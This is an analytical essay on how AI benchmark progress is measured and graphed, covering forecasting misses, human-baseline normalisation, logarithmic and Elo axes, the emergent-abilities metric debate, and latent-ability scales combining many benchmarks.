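Earlier scores were 44% on MMLU and about 7% on MATH. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their vision forecasts were much more accurate. This fits a 2016 survey of AI researchers, also described by Planned Obsolescence. Language later progressed faster than those researchers expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly.

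Forecasters can underestimate a steady trend, so their misses are not enough to show that progress suddenly accelerated. Showing that requires comparing progress before and after the supposed acceleration.

MATH had hardly any earlier trend to compare. The published record stayed at about 7% until 29 June 2022, one day before the forecast deadline, when a single paper on a model called Minerva raised it to 50.3%. If the paper had appeared two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The paper also mentions an unpublished result of about 20%, so part of the gain came before the published record showed it. Minerva is a poor guide to language models in general because it had extra training on mathematical text. Counting only correct final answers can also make gradual gains look sudden.

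MMLU is better evidence, though still limited. Its record rose by about 1.1 points a month from September 2020 to June 2022 and by 1.6 a month over the following year, to 86.4%. Progress was fast and continuing, and it may have accelerated, but three dates are too few to tell whether it did or whether the difference only reflects when companies happened to release models.

In explaining part of the miss, one forecaster recalled that Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Some groups did much better a year later. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 results fell comfortably within his own predictions and those of the platform Metaculus, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes typical forecasts for 2025 as mostly close,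 with one large underestimate on a cybersecurity test.

### Shape, rate and jumps

Progress in language differed by benchmark. Perplexity for models that used no outside text fell quickly until 2017 and then levelled off. Scores on the reading tests climbed steeply and soon neared the maximum, while scores on MATH stayed flat before rising sharply.

Systems improved at similar rates on four of the five language tests. From the first score to the human baseline, they gained about 0.9 points a month on SQuAD 1.1 (counting from August 2016), 1.1 on GLUE, 0.9 on SuperGLUE and 1.2 on MMLU. The exception is SQuAD 2.0, at 2.3, probably because methods developed for the first version carried over. A point measures something different on each test, and the designers chose the starting gaps, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Systems took longer to reach the human baseline on SuperGLUE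 than on GLUE, and longer still on MMLU, which counts against the idea that they reached it faster on each new language test.

The clearest jump came in 2018 and 2019. Systems passed the baselines of GLUE and both versions of SQuAD between September 2018 and July 2019, and Ott and colleagues also found a slight cluster of large gains in those years. The three benchmark results aren't independent, since BERT-style models drove much of the progress on all of them. The jump came well after the steepest part of the ImageNet curve. A graph of few-shot ability would show the main change from 2020 onwards.

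### Where the tests stand in 2026

The best models of 2026 score so high on SQuAD, SuperGLUE and MMLU that these tests can't distinguish between them. At that level, faulty questions matter more. Stanford HAI cites a review of invalid questions in nine benchmarks. Of the 50 most suspicious questions in each, 2% were invalid in MMLU's mathematics section and 42% in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These percentages cover only the suspicious questions, so the rates for whole tests may be much lower.

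Harder exams have replaced the earlier ones, but scores on these are also rising towards the maximum. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. The Arena leaderboard uses votes instead of an answer key. People compare two models' replies and vote, and the votes produce ratings similar to Elo. In March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other, so the strongest would win only about 54% of votes against the weakest of the four.

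## Setting a zero and a unit with human and starting scores

Benchmarks in games, vision and language use different units, so a graph that shows them together has to rescale their scores. The most widely reproduced comparison, in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), sets each benchmark's first result at −1 and its human baseline at 0. With this method, start-point normalisation, every line starts at the same height and reaches zero when a system matches the people who took the test.

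Other publications soon reused the graph or its data. Kiela and three colleagues added newer tests in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post for the company Contextual AI. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) multiplies their scale by 100, so its lines start at −100. The World Economic Forum (2024) reprinted that version with a caption about "a rapid acceleration in the capabilities of AI". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) combined the 2021 data with results from MMLU, BIG-bench and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

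### Which fields the graph covers

| Field | In the 2021 graph | Added in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet | – |
| Speech | Switchboard (transcribing conversations) | – |
| Language | GLUE, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 | SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag (predicting what happens next), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – |

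Nine of the twelve benchmarks test language models, and none tests reinforcement learning. This selection is reasonable in a paper about language testing, but the World Economic Forum's caption is about AI in general. The method also requires a human score, so it can't include perplexity or FID. As a result, the graph also omits image generation, where much of the visible progress in vision took place.

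### The formula

Contextual AI's post gives this rule:

N = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is the plotted result, H is the human score and S is the starting score, which is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The top of the fraction is the result's distance from the human score. The bottom is the initial gap between the starting and human scores, which is the unit of the scale, so a result at −0.5 has closed half of that gap.

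The rule assumes that higher scores are better. If X is an error rate, the line starts at +1 and falls, so a better system appears lower on the graph. One remedy is to turn errors into accuracy first. Another is to write the formula as

N = (X − H) / (H − S)

which gives −1 at the start whether good scores are high or low, provided the first system did worse than people. For ImageNet, take the 25.8% error that preceded AlexNet as the start and 5.1% as the human score. AlexNet's 16.4%, without extra data, is then at

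(16.4 − 5.1) / (5.1 − 25.8) = 11.3 / −20.7 = −0.55

so that one system closed almost half of the gap. SENet, the last contest winner, is at +0.14.

Atari has a human score and could be added to the graph, but an axis tall enough for its highest score would make the other lines too flat to read. With DQN's median of 79% as the start and the game testers at 100%, the initial gap is only 21 points, so Rainbow's 231% would be at +6.2 and MuZero's 2,041% at +92. Start-point normalisation works best on tests with a maximum score not far above the human one.

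### How the two reference points change a line

The same gain in points can look very different on two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 70 | 20 |
| Human score | 87 | 90 |
| Initial gap | 17 | 70 |
| Height after a gain of 8 points | −0.53 | −0.89 |
| Rise on the graph | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The line for test A rises about four times as far because its first system already scored close to the human level. Test designers have some control over the gap between the first score and the human score. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that some benchmarks are meant to be hard for the leading models of the time, which lowers the first score. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, contains tasks on which earlier models did worse than people, so its line had to start well below zero.

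SQuAD shows how the first result affects a line. The best baseline in the SQuAD paper scored 51.0 in June 2016, and by August the top score was 67.8. With the human score of 91.2 set to zero, the line rises from −1 to −0.58 in two months. If the line started in August, that jump would disappear, and the climb from August to the human baseline would cover a full unit instead of 0.58. A stronger first baseline therefore removes the early jump and makes later progress look steeper.

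Changing the human score changes both the crossing date and the unit. Suppose systems gain one point a month on test A and reach the human score of 87 after 17 months. If the people tested had scored 82, systems would have matched them after 12 months. Each point would also be a larger share of the gap between the starting and human scores, so an 8-point gain would raise the line by 0.67 instead of 0.47.

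On MMLU the two available human scores are much further apart. The estimate for experts is 89.8, while crowdworkers scored 34.5. GPT-3 started at 44 and GPT-4 reached 86.4. If the expert score is zero, GPT-4 is at −0.07, just short of human level. If the crowdworker score is zero, GPT-3 starts at +1, because it already beat the crowdworkers, and GPT-4 is at +5.5. Both lines would be correct, but readers would need to know which group's score was set to zero to interpret them.

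### What the slopes show

Each benchmark's line rises from −1 at launch to 0 when a system matches people. If that takes T years, the average slope is 1/T, so the slope shows how long the benchmark lasted, not how many points systems gained each year. GLUE lasted about 15 months and MMLU about 39, so GLUE's line is about two and a half times as steep. Yet systems gained points slightly faster on MMLU, at 1.2 a month compared with 1.1 on GLUE. MMLU's line is flatter because the difference between its starting and human scores was much larger.

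The formula affects the three claims about a common pattern differently. It only shifts and stretches the scores, so it doesn't change the shape of each curve or the dates of its jumps. But it stretches each benchmark's scores by a different amount, so that the initial gap always equals 1. Equal slopes therefore mean that systems closed their initial gaps equally fast, not that they made equal progress in ability or even gained equal numbers of points. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warns more generally against calculating slopes from benchmark scores that have no natural unit.

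The graph supports the claim that newer popular benchmarks reached their human baselines sooner after launch than older ones did. Max Roser's essay *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) reports that handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human level, while newer systems overtook people within a few years. But according to a note to the essay, part of the difference comes from when researchers began comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, its line would also have started earlier, and progress would look much slower.

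The trend is also less regular than it looks on the graph. Contextual AI's post states that systems saturated SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE, but they took about five months longer to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE. The main contrast is therefore between the two oldest tests, MNIST and Switchboard, and the rest. The post attributes the slightly gentler slope of recent curves partly to the switch to few-shot and zero-shot testing.

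The graph is also limited to popular benchmarks. Adversarial NLI, which appeared in 2020, tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, as several GLUE tasks do. People wrote its questions to try to fool the best models of the time. Kiela and colleagues report that models with over 90% accuracy on two older tests of this kind got no more than 50% on its later rounds, where guessing would give about 33%. GPT-3, with only a few examples to learn from, was barely better than chance. On the 2021 graph, the line for this test would still have been far below zero.

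Kiela and colleagues could fairly answer that their graph had a narrower purpose. Its caption describes "benchmark saturation over time", and the paper uses it to argue that fixed tests quickly stop being useful. As an alternative, they proposed Dynabench, a platform on which people keep writing new questions that the current best model gets wrong. Their argument against fixed tests only required showing roughly when systems caught up with people on each one. A crude scale is enough, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

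They also warned, right after presenting the graph, that language models were far from human ability. Kiela complained in a *Science* feature, excerpted in Slashdot's *Computers ace IQ tests but still make dumb mistakes*, that benchmarks "made it look like our models were already better than humans". Most of the problems described here come from using the graph to compare rates of progress, which it wasn't made for.

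The human score is only a rough marker even of when a test is saturated. On ImageNet, the best top-5 error more than halved in the two years after a system first beat the human score, so the test could still separate systems. A test can also stop separating the best systems before any reaches the human score.

### From a benchmark to a capability

Our World in Data's version of the graph replaces the original's benchmark names with capabilities. SQuAD 1.1 becomes "reading comprehension", BIG-Bench Hard becomes "complex reasoning" and SuperGLUE becomes "nuanced language interpretation". Our World in Data chose each label after reviewing what the benchmark mainly tests. The labels make the chart easier to read for people who don't know the benchmarks, but they also present a result on one test as a claim about a whole ability.

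The label "handwriting" is too broad for MNIST, which contains only the digits 0 to 9, so a system can exceed the human baseline without being able to read a handwritten word. "Reading comprehension" is also too broad for SQuAD 1.1, in which every answer is a phrase copied from a Wikipedia passage. In 2021, machines outscored people on SQuAD 1.1 but were still far behind them on another test with the same format and kind of passages, for which people had written questions to fool the models. "Reading comprehension" could therefore have appeared above or below zero on a graph that year, depending on which test was used.

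*AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (Mitchell, 2024) takes its title from a headline in *Nature* and disputes it. Mitchell argues that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability isn't the same as beating them at the ability, and calls such names "wishful mnemonics". One of her reasons is that a good score may predict less about a machine than about a person. Somebody who does well on a reading test can usually read other things too, whereas a machine may have relied on a clue that happens to work on that test. In one study she describes, a system for recognising skin cancer had learned to look for rulers, which were more common in photographs of malignant tumours.

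The labels also make the evidence look broader than it is. Nine of the twelve lines come from tests of language models, and the same models often set records on several of them, so the lines represent less separate abilities than their labels suggest. A well-known chart of this kind supports only the claim that systems have outscored particular groups of people on particular tests. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)*, readers usually conclude from it that deep learning has overtaken people in many cognitive areas. Printing the benchmark's name beside each line would make the narrower claim clearer. "General knowledge tests", Our World in Data's label for MMLU, is better than most because it at least makes clear that the line shows test results.

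### Other zeros and units

There are several other ways to put scores on a common scale. Take an invented test with four possible answers to each question. Guessing scores 25, the first system scores 45, a later one scores 65 and people score 85:

| Scale | Guessing | First system | Later system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to human | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Random to human | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
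| Random to perfect | 0% | 27% | 53% | 80% |
| Percentage of human score | 29% | 53% | 76% | 100% |

On every scale, the later system is halfway between the first system and people.

The random-to-human scale, used for Atari, takes the start-point formula with random guessing as the start and adds 1 to the result. Since chance performance is easy to calculate or measure, the result no longer depends on which baseline a test's designers tried. A good first system also starts higher on the scale than a bad one, instead of at the same point. But the scale still depends on which people were tested.

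The random-to-perfect scale needs no human score, so it avoids arguments about which people should represent humanity. But it does need a highest possible score, which many Atari games lack. Faulty labels can also make 100% impossible to reach legitimately. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a score of zero on a benchmark seldom means complete inability, and that a perfect score doesn't mean total mastery.

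Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* plots each year's best result as a percentage of the human baseline. This scale is easy to explain, since 105% means 5% better than the human score. The graph shows the best systems rising from about 60% of the baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Like the other graphs, it includes no games.

The main weakness of dividing by the human score is that it treats zero as the starting point, even on tests where early systems scored far higher. If AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 83.6% and the human annotator's was 94.9%, AlexNet was at 88% of the human baseline. SENet, five years later, was at 103%. Those five years therefore look like a gain of only 15 points, much less than the one-year gain on SWE-bench Verified. The result also depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. AlexNet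 made 3.2 times as many errors as the human annotator, and SENet made fewer than half as many as the annotator. The random-to-human scale gives the same result either way.

A percentile shows what share of human test takers a system beats. The *International AI Safety Report* puts OpenAI's o1 model at the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Percentiles use the whole spread of human scores instead of a single average, and they mean the same thing on tests with different scoring rules. But Codeforces users are people who enter programming contests, so the model would rank higher among the general public. Percentiles also need scores from many people, which most AI benchmarks lack.

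Steps between percentiles are uneven, too. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A system that improves from 60 to 65 rises from the 50th percentile to the 69th, but one that improves from 80 to 85 rises only from the 98th to the 99th. Near the top, large gains in points barely change the percentile, and a system that beats everyone can't rise any further.

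A graph can show more of the human range by marking several groups on the same axis. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta* does this by treating human groups, such as specialists with doctorates, as if they were models. For MMLU, even two horizontal lines, one for crowdworkers and one for experts, would prevent most of the confusion about when machines reached "human level".

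Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to use the whole world's population as the reference group. They grade each question by the share of people, p, who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in 10 can answer it, level 2 if one in 100 can, and level 3 if one in 1,000 can. The scale therefore still separates abilities at the top, where percentiles are close together. It also grades abilities such as reasoning and knowledge separately, with a base estimated for each. By this measure, current models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

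Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these questions, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. Each model received a question, the success rate of a known group, such as the pupils in an international school survey, and a description of how that group differs from humanity as a whole. The researchers checked the method by using part of a sample to predict the results of the whole sample, and the best versions had low errors. But schoolchildren differ from the world's adults much more than part of a sample differs from the whole, so the estimates for the world are less certain than those checks suggest. The method also needs human success rates for individual questions. The most careful study of people on ImageNet had only five participants, too few to estimate a success rate for each photograph.

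## Choosing the shape of the axis

In January 2017 Sarah Constantin compared progress in games, vision, speech and language on her blog, srconstantin. ImageNet accuracy had jumped in 2012 and then flattened, so she concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing. She later withdrew that conclusion. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as systems approach it, however well the research is going. When she replotted the same scores as log error, the negative logarithm of the error rate, they rose in roughly a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

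In February a second post on srconstantin plotted log error for six image benchmarks. Some of the lines were clearly straight, and all rose except possibly the line for MNIST, the test of handwritten digits. The best error rate on MNIST roughly halved from 0.7 or 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but took about 15 more years to roughly halve again, to 0.21%. That slowdown appears on either axis, so the ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain it.

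Her other findings were mixed:

| Field | Constantin's reading in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chess | Steady gains in Elo rating, with one jump in 2008 that she put down to hardware |
| Go | AlphaGo was well ahead of earlier programs, but used far more hardware and data |
| Atari | Apparently exponential growth, with no record from before deep learning to compare it with |
| Speech | A jump in 2011 with deep learning, then continued progress |
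| Translation | No clear trend in BLEU, although people rated Google's 2016 neural system much better |
| Other language tasks | Steady gains, with no sign that deep learning beat the earlier trend |

Constantin's evidence on language was reasonable for its time. The best system for recognising paraphrases used an older technique, and the first neural networks for question answering were not much better than the best models of the year before. She speculated that deep learning might suit images and sound better than symbols. Within three years, BERT-style models had produced the large gains of 2018 and 2019, and in 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues opened *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by stating that language models had "revolutionized" the field. Her description of the record up to 2016 may still be right, but new systems proved her wrong about what would follow. Her claim about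 vision could be overturned just by changing the axis.

### One record on three axes

If p is the share of correct answers, then

log error = −ln(1 − p)

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln p − ln(1 − p)

Take a system that halves its errors every year:

| Accuracy | Gain in points | Log error | Gain | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | – | 1.20 | – | 0.85 | – |
| 85% | 15 | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
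| 92.5% | 7.5 | 2.59 | 0.69 | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| 96.25% | 3.75 | 3.28 | 0.69 | 3.25 | 0.73 |

Progress slows sharply when measured in percentage points, holds steady in log error and slows slightly in log-odds. Log error and log-odds differ only by ln p, where p is the fraction of correct answers. This term hardly changes once most answers are right, so the two scales then give almost the same picture.

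Log-odds and log error axes show progress differently when scores are low. A rise from 5% to 10% correct adds 0.75 in log-odds, exactly as much as a rise from 90% to 95%. The first rise changes log error by only 0.05, while the second changes it by 0.69. Progress on a test where the first systems scored close to zero will therefore seem to stall for years on a log error axis, even if the success rate keeps doubling. This matters more for hard language tests than for ImageNet, where even early systems got most photographs right.

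The choice of axis can also change which year shows the biggest jump. In percentage points, ImageNet's biggest yearly gain came in 2012, with AlexNet. On a log-error axis, it came in 2015, because AlexNet cut errors by a factor of 1.6, while the best results of 2014 and 2015 cut them by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

Some conclusions don't depend on the shape of the axis. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines whether AlexNet's gain was worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It wasn't, whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. However, the previous rate comes from only two years of contest data, so this is a weak test on any axis.

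Logarithms also magnify faults in a benchmark. Suppose a system's genuine errors halve from 28% to 14%, 7% and 3.5%, but another 2% of answers always count as wrong because the labels are bad. The reported errors are 30%, 16%, 9% and 5.5%. The gains in log error therefore shrink from 0.63 to 0.58 and then 0.49, a slowdown caused entirely by the labels.

### Elo ratings are logarithms of odds

Games already have a logarithmic scale. Solving the Elo formula for the rating lead D gives

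D = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

Doubling the odds adds 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. Here is a player who doubles its odds against a fixed opponent every year, ignoring draws:

| Year | Odds of winning | Share of games won | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 120 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 241 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 361 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 482 |

The odds of winning grow exponentially, the rating grows linearly and the share of wins levels off. Progress in games may therefore seem exponential and progress in vision linear only because the graphs use different axes.

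Constantin compared Elo with log error, and both of her lines looked straight. The exact counterpart of Elo is log-odds, since an Elo lead is about 174 times the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Using log-odds for vision makes its progress somewhat easier to compare with that in games in shape, but not in rate. Doubling the odds of beating a Go program and doubling the odds of labelling a photograph correctly are different achievements, even if both add 120 points.

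Elo ratings also have no true zero, so percentage differences between them are meaningless. Stanford HAI reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, a figure it apparently got by dividing 1,503 by 1,464. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut that lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted result. The 39-point difference is the meaningful figure, and it implies that the American model would win about 56% of votes.

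### Can an Atari score be read as odds?

Constantin thought the exponential trend in Atari scores would "still be plausibly linear in Elo score". She compared the human-normalised score with the Elo formula, in which the ratio of two players' expected scores is a power of ten. But a score in the Elo formula is the share of games won against an opponent, while an Atari score is the number of points earned in a game that the agent and the human tester play separately.

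Reading the ratio as odds gives strange results. A perfect game of Pong is worth 118% of the tester's score, which would be a lead of only 29 Elo points, even though no agent could play Pong better. The agent that reached 226,717% in James Bond would lead by 1,342 points. An agent that does worse than random play has a negative normalised score, but odds can't be negative.

A score ratio also leaves out how much scores vary. If one agent always gets 200 points and another always gets 100, the first wins every comparison. If their scores vary widely around those same averages, the first might win only 60% of comparisons. Finding the real odds would require running both agents many times and counting how often each scores higher, which can't be done from published averages. A logarithmic axis is still a sensible way to fit Atari scores on a page, but a straight line on it only means that scores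 grew by a constant factor.

### How a metric can create a jump

Researchers publicly disputed the choice of axis for graphs of "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. These graphs use model size or compute as the horizontal axis instead of the date, but the same mathematics applies to a graph over time.

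Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the metric produces most of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in this case, digits. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, an answer has L tokens, and mistakes are independent. An all-or-nothing metric then gives

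accuracy ≈ p^L

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). The second is a straight line in p and the first is not:

| Each digit right | Wrong digits out of 5 | All 5 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

As the first column rises in equal steps, the ten-digit score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.6% will usually get none of 50 questions right.

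Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, accuracy jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-bench, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and one that gives a multiple-choice question full marks or none.

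They also deliberately produced jumps in vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. A small network's accuracy on handwritten digits rose gradually with its size, but when they gave credit only for getting a whole group of digits right, the same family of networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Scoring may therefore partly explain a sharper curve in language than in vision, because each ImageNet answer is a label for one photograph, while an answer on a mathematics test depends on a long chain of steps.

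"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns against searching too widely. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a million), and a few would show a jump by luck alone.

### Replies and later evidence

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and gets little help from 37. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the related example of an athlete whose jumps get gradually higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, so the abrupt curve can be the one that matters to the user.

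This is a good defence of the metric, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because usefulness can jump without a jump in what the model has learned.

Wei's other, stronger objection is that some jumps remain even when the measure is smooth, such as a bend in the loss on transliterating phonetic symbols. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made the same point in Quanta Magazine (2024). Better evidence soon came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted test scores against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at the 25% that guessing gives until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, also began to rise at that point.

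Du and colleagues also show how a smooth metric can mislead. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved even before the threshold, but this reflected less confidence in wrong answers and little gain in knowledge. The early models still scored no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options 25% regardless of the question (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75).

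Chance in training also affects the shape of a graph. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any seen in training and one that mostly couldn't. The split remained on a continuous measure of error, and the share of networks that succeeded grew gradually with size. A graph with one network per size may therefore show a sudden jump where the average over many networks rises more smoothly, and almost every graph of records has only one training run per point.

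In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a single correct token during training. The p^L effect doesn't arise with one token, yet the probability stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the version from before the jump recovered most of the gain. The models were small, with at most 410 million weights, but the jump is hard to dismiss as an effect of the metric.

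*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. That seems right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, but they were careful not to claim that sudden changes never happen.

Prediction has been a harder test for both sides. Wei noted that nobody had used a smooth metric to forecast a jump in exact match. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, came close by letting small models try each question up to 100,000 times, which revealed success rates of around one in 100,000. From the known relation between loss and model size N, they derived

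success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line against log N. They extended that line to predict a larger model's score on a programming test before training it, and were off by only 0.05%. On some tasks, however, progress accelerated and the line bent.

This approach works less well for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that the probability of the correct answer follows computation closely when measured against everything the model could write. The link weakens when only the listed options count, because the result then also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong options change. Using the Brier score didn't restore the link. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024)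 reports that small models given extra training on the task can be used to predict where performance will jump, up to four times the computation ahead.

### Reasons for choosing an axis

When a test has a maximum score, raw points are a poor measure of whether research is slowing, because gains must eventually shrink as scores approach the maximum. Log-odds suits tests on which scores rose from near the bottom of the range to near the top. Log error is simpler if early systems already got most answers right.

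The choice of axis also depends on the consequences of errors, which can favour raw points. Suppose a post office pays a clerk a fixed sum to correct each misread address. Cutting errors from 30% to 15% saves 15 corrections per hundred letters, while cutting them from 7.5% to 3.75% saves fewer than four, so the diminishing gains shown by raw points are real. But if one mistake ruins a long job, the average number of steps per mistake matters more. Across the same series of error rates, that average rises from 3.3 to 6.7, 13.3 and 26.7, which is exponential growth. A system that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step raises its chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 61%.

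An axis is also easier to defend if it predicts something else. Elo differences predict the results of games, and Hu and colleagues' double logarithm predicted the score of a model that didn't exist yet.

A straight line is a poor reason to choose an axis, because anyone can straighten a record that rises every year by spacing the marks on the axis so that each year's score is one step above the last. Doing this separately for games, vision and language would give three perfect lines and no information about whether the fields progressed alike. The axis therefore has to be chosen before anyone sees which one gives a straight line, and where possible it should be the same for every field. Constantin switched to log error for an independent reason, that accuracy has a ceiling, and then tried it on more benchmarks. This is better than trying axes until one gives a straight line, though she still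 judged straightness by eye.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates the value of recording a prediction before scoring. The researchers predicted that restraint in giving advice would jump between particular model sizes. It didn't, but a measure of emotional calibration jumped at a different point in the size range. They admit that without the written prediction, they would have explained afterwards why emotional calibration was the right measure.

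The choice of axis still affects conclusions about recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A researcher who chose a single measure after seeing the results could have picked the fourth and left that evidence out.

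## Estimating one ability from many tests

Two systems that both score 99% on a benchmark look equal on any axis, and so do two early systems that both score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty into one long scale. For the years before 2022, this method can't place Atari agents, image classifiers and language models on the same scale, as a few lines of algebra show, so we can't use it to find which field improved fastest.

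### How the scale works

Ho and colleagues give each system one number for its ability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. Then

expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians call this a latent ability model, because nobody observes the ability directly. It closely resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

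For example, two tests might each have a slope of 1, with the difficulty of the easy one set at 0. System A scores 73% on the easy test. Since logistic(1) is 0.73, A's ability is 1. A scores 27% on the hard test, and since logistic(−1) is 0.27, that test's difficulty must be 2. System B takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its ability is 3.

| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) |
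|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| System B (ability 3) | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

The comparison works because A took both tests. Without A's 27%, the only scores would be 73% on one test and 73% on the other, and we couldn't tell which system was better. With real data, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once.

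The slope describes how sharply a test separates systems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). When a system's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Progress would therefore look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

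### The trend and how far back it goes

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They dropped systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores help little in putting the benchmarks on a common scale. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

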